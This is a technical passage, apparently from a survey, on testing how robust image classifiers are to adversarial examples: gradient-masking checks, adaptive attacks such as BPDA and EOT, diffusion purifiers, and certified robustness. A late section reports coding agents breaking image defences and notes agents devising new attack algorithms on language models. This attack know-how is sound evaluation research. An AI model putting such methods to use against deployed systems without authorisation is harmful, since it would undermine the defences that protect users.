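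With an unlimited budget, accuracy should fall to zero, and it should never rise as the budget grows. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images, adds that robustness at small budgets is more likely to be genuine if the model consistently fails at larger ones. The Twins network is an exception, because its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was zero from 8/255 upwards, yet the 24.3 percent at 4/255 was almost entirely false. The VGG-16 network would have passed a test at 64/255 and failed one at 255/255, so it is better to test several budgets.

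Attacks with many steps should succeed more often than attacks with one. If they don't, the longer search has probably got stuck. An accuracy that stops falling as the number of steps grows is harder to interpret, because the attack may have found the highest loss or may be unable to change the image. For example, if the gradient is zero on a ballot image, PGD gives the same result after 20 steps as after 20,000.

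Random search should not succeed where a gradient attack fails. Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more points within the budget. If this finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack is inadequate. Finding none shows little, because random noise is a weak attack. For a linear score with equally large weights on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the worst l-infinity perturbation changes the score by about √3,072, or 55, times as much as typical random noise of the same size. *Keep It Real* uses randomness more informatively, by replacing a defence's gradient with random noise during the attack. For one compression method, the attack did about as well with noise as with the gradient, so the gradient had been of little use.

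An evaluator can also check the gradient directly against finite differences. For a direction v of length 1 and a small step η, the two sides of

v · ∇ₓL(x) ≈ (L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η

should nearly agree. *DRIFT* (2025) applies this check to a randomised defence on ImageNet, with ten random directions per image and steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The gradients had a median length of 1.67, and the two sides mostly differed by 0.001 to 0.01. The paper concludes that the defence does not mask gradients. If those are absolute differences, the evidence is weak. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so a gradient of length 1.67 has a typical slope of only about 0.004 in a random direction. The discrepancy would be about as large as the slopes themselves. Testing along the gradient's own direction would be more informative.

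Finite differences can also agree with a useless gradient. On the ballot images with zero gradients, the computed loss is zero at x and every nearby point, so both sides of the formula are zero. Imbalanced gradients also pass this check because they are accurate locally.

### The first-order stationarity condition

Another approach is to measure whether an attack has finished climbing. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, to monitor the attacks used in training. After k steps of an attack on the image x⁰, it is

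c(xᵏ) = max over x in 𝒳 of ⟨x − xᵏ, ∇ₓL(xᵏ)⟩,

where 𝒳 is the set of points within the l-infinity budget ε of x⁰, and the angle brackets multiply matching entries and add the results. FOSC is the largest further increase in loss that the current gradient predicts within the budget. It equals

c(xᵏ) = ε‖∇ₓL(xᵏ)‖₁ − ⟨xᵏ − x⁰, ∇ₓL(xᵏ)⟩.

For an image with three values, a budget of 0.03, a gradient of (2, −1, 0.5) and a current perturbation of (0.03, −0.03, −0.03), the first term is 0.03 × 3.5 = 0.105 and the second is 0.06 + 0.03 − 0.015 = 0.075, so FOSC is 0.03. All of it comes from the third value of the perturbation, which is at the wrong end of its range. Moving that value to +0.03 reduces FOSC to zero if the gradient stays the same.

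FOSC is zero when every value is at the end of its range that the gradient points toward, or when the gradient itself is zero. A low FOSC therefore can't rule out masking, since the ballot images with zero gradients have a perfect score. The formula also ignores the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, so FOSC can stay positive when an attack can't move the pixels any further in the gradient's direction. When Wang and colleagues grouped CIFAR-10 adversarial examples by FOSC, the groups with lower values had lower accuracy and higher loss.

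*Auto-ART* uses the name FOSC for a different quantity, the mean norm of the gradient. A large gradient is not in itself a sign of masking, and often makes a network easy to attack. In the example above, the gradient is just as large after the attack has converged as before, which is why Wang and colleagues reject the gradient norm as a criterion. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant also changes the norm without changing any prediction. If Auto-ART's threshold of 0.1 applied to the l2 norm, it would flag the *DRIFT* network, whose median norm of 1.67 is healthy according to the *DRIFT* paper, and pass the ballot images with zero gradients. Auto-ART's reported detection rate of 92 percent is therefore not evidence about the original FOSC.

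### Masking in TRADES training

TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training. It minimises the ordinary loss plus β times a penalty for differences between the network's outputs on an image and on an adversarial version of it. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that the method masks gradients in some training runs but not others, even with identical settings. The table shows two CIFAR-100 runs that differ only in their random seed.

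| Run | No attack | PGD, ten steps | APGD, cross-entropy | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 23.93% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Masked | 55.93% | 28.72% | 19.24% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The masked run has higher accuracy than the regular run under short PGD, but only about half the accuracy under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues used ten-step PGD to choose which checkpoint of each network to keep. This is common practice, but it favours checkpoints that mask gradients.

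They then trained ten networks for each combination of settings and counted a run as masked if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square. With β = 1, all ten runs were masked at every batch size and learning rate. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, ten runs were masked with batches of 128 images, seven with 256 and none with 512. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 at the smallest batch size also reduced the number of masked runs to zero. With β = 6, no combination produced more than one masked run.

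In the masked run, FOSC jumped during training while accuracy under PGD barely changed. A second measure, the average cosine similarity between gradient signs at different steps of an attack, changed sharply in the same epoch. In some epochs, the network classified the perturbed training images more accurately than the unaltered ones. Li and colleagues think the network had overfitted to the training attack, so that gradient attacks could hardly change its outputs. Some runs later recovered on their own: FOSC fell almost to zero, and accuracy on unaltered training images dropped slightly. Based on these recoveries, they suggest adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold.

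The TRADES evidence is convincing because the results of the Square attack support the FOSC measurements. Measurements of an attack's path are much harder to interpret alone. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, once with an l-infinity budget of 0.1 and once with 0.2. Under PGD at 0.2, the two versions had accuracies of 8.35 and 68.24 percent. But their average loss rose along similar curves during an attack, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that such curves do not measure robustness and that the step at which each image is first misclassified separates the networks better.

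Durgule recorded the loss curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks have similar robust accuracies (72.98 and 75.26 percent), so we would expect the curves to be similar too. But at the first step, the average similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. Durgule takes this to mean that a robust network can have poorly aligned gradients. The second network may also be masking its gradients, in which case the measured robust accuracy of 68.24 percent is too high. The study used only PGD, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. A black-box attack would be a good next test.

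### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these warning signs into automatic tests. Each of their six indicators detects one way in which a gradient attack can fail on an image:

1. Unavailable gradients: the gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error.
2. Unstable predictions: the loss differs by 10 percent or more, on average, at 100 random points within an l2 distance of 0.001.
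3. Silent success: the attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that is not one.
4. Incomplete optimisation: the last ten steps still account for at least 1 percent of the total improvement in the loss.
5. Transfer failure: the result fools the substitute network used for the attack but not the real one.
6. Unconstrained attack failure: the attack fails even without a budget.

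The third is a programming error, which Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries. They advise testing for the first two on a few images before running the full attack, since either would make that attack pointless. The table gives their results for seven defences, each tested on 100 images.

| Defence | Indicators triggered by the original evaluation | Original robust accuracy | After fixing the attack |
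|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 1, 6 | 95% | 1% |
| Keeping only the largest activations | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 2, 3, 4 | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 4, 6 | 48% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 4, 6 | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 1, 5 | 74% | 1% |
| Extra class for rejected inputs | 4, 6 | 75% | 3% |

None of the indicators triggered on two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network with zero robust accuracy and one of an adversarially trained network with 48 percent. For the defence that keeps only the largest activations, some indicators still triggered after the repairs, so the robust accuracy of 9 percent measured then is probably also too high.

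Changing the loss does not always make an attack stronger. Against defensive distillation, APGD left accuracy at 99 percent with cross-entropy and 0 percent with the DLR loss. Against the detector, it left accuracy at 3 percent with cross-entropy and 68 percent with DLR. An evaluator who uses only one of these losses could greatly overestimate the robustness of one of the defences.

Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't prove that no bugs remain. Even if no indicator triggers, a stronger attack may still succeed.

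### Planting adversarial examples

An evaluator can test an attack more directly by giving it a network that is certain to have adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build one from the defended network itself. For each test image they do the following:

1. Sample random points well inside the budget around the image, and one or more points exactly at its limit.
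2. Pass all of them through every layer of the network except the last, and keep the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer to put the image and the inner points in one class and the points at the limit in another. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network. The points at the limit are adversarial examples within the budget, so a good attack should find one.
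5. Try about as many random points as the attack tried, to see how easy the task is.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They applied the test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations were too weak, and 11 of the evaluations failed. For one defence that nobody had broken before, the original attack scored 0.04. The evaluation code had left part of the network in training mode, so the network changed during the attack. Correcting this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the score to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15 percent to 1 percent or less.

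The two misses had different causes. In one, the evaluators ran a sound attack but used the network's predictions as labels instead of the correct answers. On some images that the network had misclassified, the attack therefore changed the prediction to the correct one. The test cannot detect this error because its modified network always classifies the starting image correctly. In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random sampling succeeded more than 75 percent of the time.

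The test can be made harder by moving the new class boundary closer to the planted points, which leaves a smaller region for the attack to find. On one defence, PGD, APGD and FAB had left robust accuracies of 32.32, 8.16 and 0.71 percent respectively. As the test got harder, the scores of PGD and APGD fell, while FAB still found an example every time. If the test is too hard, even a good attack may fail, so Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If random search does about as well as the attack at that difficulty, the attack is poor.

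Defences that reject suspicious inputs need two versions of the test. In the first, the planted examples get past the detector. In the second, the attack has to find an example that the detector rejects, which exposes attacks that ignore the detector. For one such defence, the original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99 percent to below 12 percent.

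Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, since an attack may find the planted examples and miss the natural ones. An attack that fails can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks that broke defences in the study scored below 0.95, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

### A separate check for every norm

A network can have useful gradients under one norm and misleading ones under another. Tramèr and Boneh found this in a network trained on MNIST against l-infinity perturbations up to 0.3. The Boundary Attack and its successor, Boundary Attack++, are black-box attacks that use only the predicted class.

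| Attack on the l-infinity-trained network | Budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, PGD | 0.3 | 91.1% |
| l-infinity, Boundary Attack++ | 0.3 | 98.5% |
| l2, PGD | 2 | 78.1% |
| l2, Boundary Attack | 2 | 14.0% |

Under l-infinity, PGD beats the black-box attack, as it should. Under l2, PGD misses most of the adversarial examples. The network's accuracy under l2 PGD is 78.1 percent, which is even higher than the 74.7 percent for a network trained against l2 perturbations. Yet the l2-trained network's robustness is largely genuine, since its accuracy is still 71.8 percent under all the l2 attacks combined.

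Tramèr and Boneh traced the masking to the network's first layer, which had learned filters of the form max(0, a(x − 0.3)). These filters output zero until a pixel's value exceeds 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so an l-infinity attack limited to 0.3 can't activate the filters there, and the loss it maximizes is flat but smooth. An l2 budget of 2 is enough to turn four black pixels fully white, which activates the filters strongly. But their gradient is zero at a black pixel, so PGD has no information about which four to choose.

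Networks trained against l-infinity, l1 and l2 together learned the same filters. The one trained with the MAX strategy had 75.7 percent accuracy under l2 PGD but 59.7 percent under the Boundary Attack. Its training included l2 PGD examples, so adversarial training can itself produce masking if the training attack relies on gradients. An evaluator who reports union accuracy should therefore run the masking checks, including at least one gradient-free attack, under every norm in the union.

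## Escalating to attacks adapted to the defence

AutoAttack runs the same four searches on every network, so a defence can stop all four and still be weak. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built such a defence by putting a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, freezing the classifier, and adversarially training the denoiser for at most one epoch. The denoiser hardly changes an image, but it masks the gradients. They also built ensembles of three models that pick one at random for every query. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at the usual l-infinity limit. In the last column, the attacker leaves the denoiser out when computing gradients.

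| Model | PGD | Square | PGD, denoiser left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary networks, one picked at random | 2% | 76% | not run |
| One network with a denoiser | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Three networks with denoisers, one picked at random | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The denoiser stops PGD. The random choice of network stops Square, presumably because Square compares scores that may come from different networks. In the most extreme case, an ensemble of adversarially trained classifiers with denoisers kept 90.8 percent accuracy under AutoAttack's methods, but only 18.2 percent on adversarial examples that Boytsov and colleagues made for the classifiers without the denoisers. RobustBench does not accept random models, but a developer can run AutoAttack on one and publish the score.

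A fixed suite is therefore a minimum test. After it comes the adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

### Thirteen defences attacked again

By 2020 most papers on new defences included an adaptive attack, but often a poor one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, twelve of them for images, and weakened or broke every one. Three of the original papers had no explicit adaptive test. The attacks needed no new techniques, and the teams behind twelve of the papers confirmed the results. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 defences.

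| Defence | Reported accuracy | After the new attack | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the largest activations, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Gradient estimated from 20,000 small perturbations |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | Longer and more varied search |
| Ensemble based on error-correcting codes | 57% | 5% | Numerically fragile operations removed, several target classes |
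| Averaging over random blends with other images, with adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% | Gradients averaged over the blends |
| Classifier with a detector for each class | 30% | 11% | One target class at a time |

One common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to leave part of the defence out of the attack. The paper on random blends, for example, generated adversarial examples with ordinary attacks and then averaged them, so the blending was never part of the search.

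Some attacks maximised a loss that could be higher for an image that failed than for one that succeeded. In the defence with a detector for each class, an adversarial example has to fool the classifier and only the detector for the class it predicts, but the original attack tried to fool all the detectors at once. Suppose there are three wrong classes, a detector accepts an image if its score is above zero, and the attack maximises the sum of the scores. An image with scores of 1, −1 and −1 can succeed if the classifier predicts the first class, but its sum is −1. An image with three scores of −0.1 fails for every class, yet its sum is −0.3, so even a perfect search would choose it over the first image.

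Complicated attacks also failed on defences that simpler ones broke. One defence computes four loss terms for each class and combines them into a score. Its designers attacked the whole defence at once and found no adversarial examples, even with large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that one term largely determined the scores. They attacked that term, with an adjustment to evade the defence's detector, and reduced accuracy to 1 percent.

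A weak attack is also a problem when developers use it for adversarial training. Several defences presented as improvements on adversarial training turned out to be less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training had failed to find strong adversarial examples.

### The order of escalation

These cases suggest an order that starts with the changes that take the least work and are easiest to check:

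1. Run the standard suite and the checks for gradient masking. This takes no design work, and it may already break the defence.
2. Add steps and restarts, and vary the step size. A search that has not finished gives too high an accuracy. For the ensemble trained for diversity, tripling PGD's step size lowered accuracy from 48 to 26 percent. Using 250 steps lowered it to 10 percent, three repeats to 7, and a different attack on the remaining images to zero.
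3. Try other losses. A network trained with an unusual loss may give cross-entropy attacks little to follow. One defence trains the network to place each class near a fixed target vector. An attack on the distance to those vectors reduced its accuracy to under 0.5 percent.
4. Replace parts that block the gradient with a differentiable stand-in. This comes after the loss because a stand-in introduces errors of its own. Tramèr and colleagues regard it as a last resort when a loss is not differentiable.
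5. Average over any randomness, so that the attack doesn't fit one random draw and fail on the next.
6. Write a loss for the defence. This requires the most understanding of how the defence works, and every added term is another place for a mistake.

The order is not strict. If a defence is obviously random, the evaluator should average from the start.

Detectors often need the last step. An ordinary attack may produce an image that the classifier gets wrong with suspiciously high confidence, which a detector can notice. The evaluator can instead pick an unaltered image x\* from another class and minimise

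‖z(x′) − z(x\*)‖²,

where z is the list of class scores. The altered image x′ then gets scores like those of a real image, so a detector that looks at the scores has little to go on. Against one such detector, this loss reduced accuracy to 17 percent, and averaging over the detector's random noise reduced it to zero.

### Stand-ins for blocked gradients

Many defences process the image before classifying it. Write the defended model as f(g(x)), where g is the processing and f the classifier. By the chain rule, the gradient that an attack needs is

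∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), at z = g(x),

where J_g(x) holds the slope of every output of g with respect to every input. If g rounds colour values, all those slopes are zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues proposed, runs the real g in the forward pass but uses the slopes of a smooth stand-in g′ in the backward pass:

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ J_g′(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), at z = g(x).

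The simplest stand-in is the identity, g′(x) = x, so BPDA uses the classifier's gradient at the processed image unchanged. Suppose a defence rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 1/16. A value of 0.520 becomes 0.500, and small changes to it have no effect. If the classifier's gradient at 0.500 is positive, BPDA still keeps raising the original value. Once that value passes 0.531, the rounded value jumps to 0.5625. The attack can cross this threshold because an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows values up to 0.551.

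The identity approximates g well only if g changes images little. *Keep It Real* compares it with a neural network trained to imitate g. The attacks take ten steps at 8/255 against an ImageNet ResNet-50. The defences compress the image and reconstruct it. Hyperprior, HiFiC and CRDR are learned compression models, and the last two can invent plausible detail to make the result look realistic. For JPEG, the first column uses a smooth version of the method.

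| Compression method | Gradient through the method | Identity stand-in | Trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.72% | 3.18% | 0.02% |
| JPEG | 5.19% | 10.01% | 0.24% |
| HiFiC | 6.65% | 32.19% | 7.98% |
| CRDR, high realism | 23.92% | 50.77% | 26.64% |

Attacks on Hyperprior fail with its own gradient but succeed with either stand-in. For HiFiC and CRDR, the real gradient works best and the identity is a poor substitute. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports the same pattern more widely. Filters and JPEG stay close to the identity, while diffusion-based purifiers make structured changes even to unaltered images, so the identity approximates them poorly. An evaluator should attack with both the real gradient and a stand-in where possible, and count an image as a failure for the defence if either attack succeeds.

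### Averaging over randomness

If a defence makes random choices r, the attacker wants an image that fails for most of them. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, follows the gradient of the average loss, which it estimates from N random draws:

∇ₓ E[L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓL(f_rₙ(x), y), for n = 1, …, N.

An attack that averages the gradient over too few random draws mostly follows noise, which can make the defence look robust. Suppose that the gradient for one colour value has a mean of 0.1 over the random choices and a standard deviation of 1. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a single draw has the right sign 54 percent of the time, an average of ten draws 62 percent, and an average of 128 draws 87 percent.

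Attacks often have to combine BPDA and EOT. One of the thirteen defences discards random pixels and fills them in with an algorithm that has no useful gradient. Its designers attacked it with BPDA but not EOT. Tramèr and colleagues used both and reduced its accuracy to 15 percent.

### Diffusion-based purification

Defences that purify images with a diffusion model combine most of these difficulties. A diffusion model is a network trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. The defence adds random noise to the input,

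x(t\*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε, where ε is Gaussian noise and α sets the mixture,

and then lets the diffusion model remove the noise in many small steps before an ordinary classifier sees the result. The noise should drown the adversarial perturbation, and the model should restore a natural picture. DiffPure is the best-known version.

Computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through every denoising step, which takes more memory than most hardware has, so early evaluations used approximations. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) questioned testing purifiers with attacks designed for adversarially trained networks. *ADBM* (2024) found the adaptive tests of DiffPure still insufficient and tested with exact gradients, many EOT draws and more steps. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributed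 the apparent robustness mainly to randomness, which hides effective attack directions, and concluded that the models cannot remove adversarial perturbations.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found errors in all the earlier code for exact gradients. To save memory, this code stores the intermediate images and recomputes each denoising step during the backward pass. But rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass, and the random noise could differ too. Some purifiers also use the original image to guide the denoising, and the code ignored that path when computing gradients. Most evaluations averaged over few random draws because they ran them one after another. Kassis and colleagues ran them in parallel, up to 128 per step on CIFAR-10.

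Kassis and colleagues also counted the defence as having failed if any of several purifications of an image led to an error, as the earlier attack paper *DiffHammer* had proposed. Previous studies had usually purified the final adversarial image once and recorded whether the classifier was right, but an attacker who can resubmit an image gets new random noise each time. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. GDMP is a guided purifier, and MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance.

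| Defence | What counts as a failure | Earlier figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Error on a single purification | 62.11% | 48.05% |
| DiffPure | Error on any of 10 | 36.91% | 17.19% |
| GDMP | Error on a single purification | 24.53% | 19.53% |
| GDMP | Error on any of 10 | 31.05% | 7.03% |
| MimicDiffusion | As published; then error on any of 128 | 92.67% | 2.73% |

The gradients and the way of counting both affect measured robustness. Better gradients lowered DiffPure's score by 14 points under the old way of counting. In the any-of-ten rows, the earlier figures come from plain PGD and the corrected ones from AutoAttack, so part of those drops may come from AutoAttack's stronger search.

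The any-of-ten rule is strict. If each purification independently had a 10 percent chance of failing, only 35 percent of images would pass all ten. But the rule doesn't explain the collapse in accuracy, because DiffPure classified 89.06 percent of unaltered images correctly under it. A majority vote over ten purifications is a fairer test of the defence's potential. With this vote, accuracy under attack was 39.45 percent for DiffPure and 16.8 percent for GDMP. DiffPure's accuracy under BPDA was 72.27 percent in the same test, so an evaluator who relied on BPDA would have overestimated the defence by more than 30 points.

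Attacks designed for purifiers gained little over the plain attack once the gradients were corrected. *DiffHammer* argues that averaging gradients can mislead an attack because only some purifications are vulnerable, so its method concentrates on those. With corrected gradients, that method beat the plain attack by three images out of 256 on DiffPure under majority voting, and did more than 8 points worse on GDMP. These results fit Tramèr and colleagues' advice to keep attacks simple.

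Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together, because purification removes these smooth changes less easily than fine noise. Under majority voting, the attack reduced accuracy to between 0 and 3.13 percent for every purifier they tested. It limits the LPIPS perceptual distance to 0.05 but has no norm limit, so these figures don't measure how the defences perform under a norm limit of 8/255.

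*TARO* (2026) repeats this attack with 20 EOT draws. A DiffPure variant fell to 0.0 percent accuracy, but the paper's own purifier stayed substantially more robust, including against adversarial images made for the DiffPure variant. That transfer test is weak evidence, because the images target a different purifier. In a similar earlier case, Lee and Kim tested their improved purifier only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, as *Keep It Real* points out. A small later test in *Keep It Real* put that purifier's accuracy at about 20 percent at 8/255.

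### Compression compared with diffusion

Compression defences are much easier to test thoroughly. CRDR takes 1.5 seconds to process 100 images, while Lee and Kim's purifier takes over an hour. The compression models in the study are also deterministic, so an attacker doesn't need to average over randomness. *Keep It Real* argues that realistic reconstruction makes a defence genuinely harder to attack, and supports this with CRDR, whose realism can be adjusted. The table shows accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images at 8/255.

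| PGD steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 200 | 1.70% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 1.52% | 6.46% |

High realism helps at every length of attack, but most of the apparent robustness disappears with more steps. The study's main comparison of adaptive attacks uses only ten steps, so it considerably overstates how much accuracy high realism preserves. More of the benefit remains at 4/255, where accuracy after 400 steps is 19.22 percent with high realism and 7.68 percent with low realism. Adding CRDR to eleven leading RobustBench models still lowered the accuracy of all of them. Compression may slow an attacker down, but there is little reason to prefer it to adversarial training.

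### When to stop

An evaluator can stop once accuracy falls below the level the defence needs, or once the defended network does no better than the same network without the defence. The defence that averages random blends kept 43.9 percent accuracy under the new attack, but its adversarially trained baseline had 42.5 percent, so the blends added only 1.4 percentage points.

It is harder to know when to stop attacking if accuracy stays high. One useful experiment is to remove the suspicious part of the defence and attack again. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the step that discards and restores pixels, their attack did not get stronger. The remaining 15 percent accuracy therefore seems to come from the trained classifier rather than from the preprocessing obstructing the attack.

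Before accepting a high figure, the evaluator should at least have seen that:

- doubling the steps, restarts or random draws no longer changes the result noticeably
- the attack reaches zero accuracy when the perturbation limit is removed
- the attack finds adversarial examples planted in a modified copy of the network
- every part of the defence that could obstruct an attack has had an attack aimed at it.

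CRDR would fail the first condition at ten steps. It would come close to meeting it at 400 steps, where the last doubling changed the result for 50 of 5,000 images.

Even when an attack is adapted to the defence, its failure proves only that this search found no adversarial examples for the images tested. Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. The failure is better evidence of robustness when people who did not design the defence have also tried and failed to break it. They can build on earlier work if the evaluator publishes the code and describes the failed attacks, which papers often leave out.

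### Attacks written by AI agents

Software can already automate the early steps. For example, Scionis and colleagues used greedy search to build ensembles of known attacks, but this method cannot identify from a defence's code which part blocks the gradient. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues held that adaptive attacks could not be automated at all. Language models that write and run code have since weakened that claim.

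*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on 75 implementations of image defences. Of these, 51 come from real research code, and 24 are versions that Google researchers rewrote for a self-study course to make them easy to analyse. The agent gets the code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half its original level. The lower two rows come from the conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025).

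| Agent | Simplified defences | Real code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Success on the simplified defences poorly predicts success on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 perform almost equally well on the simplified defences, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many of the real-code defences.

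The agents in the earlier version worked through four tasks. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form and made 22 differentiable. It carried out a useful single-step attack on 13 and a successful PGD attack on 11. Some of the difficulties were ordinary software problems, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Other failures came from the hard part of escalation. In one case, the agent replaced a blocked gradient with the sum of the input pixels, which gives the attack no useful direction. When a gradient existed but misled the attack, the agent never found the right fix.

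These results are for 2025 models, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the figures don't show what an attacker can do now. In related work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents with access to earlier attacks and their results devised new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

### Fixed suites when adaptive attacks are cheap

The 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At those prices, lack of expertise is no longer a good reason to skip adaptive testing, and developers should assume that attackers will try adaptive attacks too. A good score on a fixed suite is therefore weaker evidence of security.

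Agents also suit this task because a successful attack is easy to verify. The evaluator only has to check that each altered image is within the limit and that the defended model misclassifies it, without needing to trust the agent or understand its method.

An agent's failure to break a defence is much less informative than a success. Suppose 90 percent of new defences are breakable and an agent breaks 37 percent of the breakable ones. If it fails on a defence, the chance that the defence is breakable falls only from 90 to 85 percent. With an agent that breaks 90 percent of the breakable ones, the chance would fall to 47 percent. An evaluator citing an agent's failure as evidence should therefore first measure how often that agent succeeds on defences with known weaknesses, preferably ones whose published attacks it has not seen.

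The fixed suite remains the better tool for comparing models, since it runs the same attacks on all of them and others can repeat it exactly. An agent's result depends on the model it runs on, the time allowed and partly on luck. Evaluators can use the suite's score to rank models and spot regressions between versions, and report the lowest accuracy under any attack, fixed or adaptive, as the estimate of robustness.

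## Certified robustness under several norms

An image may be unsafe even if a well-adapted attack fails on it. A certificate can prove that some of these images are safe. Using both methods divides the test images into three groups: those with a successful attack, those with a proof of safety, and those with neither. The share of images in the third group is the gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy.

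Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report these shares in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* for CIFAR-10 networks trained to be certifiable under l-infinity. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds per image, and images are undecided if it ran out of time.

| Network and budget | Unaltered images | Certified (lower bound) | Undecided | Upper bound |
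|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |

At 8/255, the bounds are less than 1.4 points apart. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy but the higher upper bound, so these results don't show which network is more robust.

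### Randomized smoothing

Proofs about the inside of a large network take too much computation. Randomized smoothing avoids them by building a new classifier around the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for it. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that the base network f gives most often to noisy copies of the image:

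g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every value.

Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the top class and p_B an upper bound on that of the runner-up. The prediction of g cannot change within the l2 radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A simplifies this to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

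The proof is based on the worst case for an image x that an attacker shifts by δ. Among all base classifiers that return the top class with probability p_A around x, the worst one has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability of returning that class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, a shift of length 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.61, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 0.5, beyond which another class can become more likely. The argument does not depend on the network's size or design. The guarantee is tight because, for any longer shift, some base classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer.

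Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them:

1. Train the base network on images with added noise, so that it can recognise noisy copies.
2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the test image and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
3. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get the candidate class. Reusing the first 100 would bias the count upwards.
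4. Compute a lower confidence bound p_A that has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being too high. About 90,300 matching copies give a bound of 0.9.
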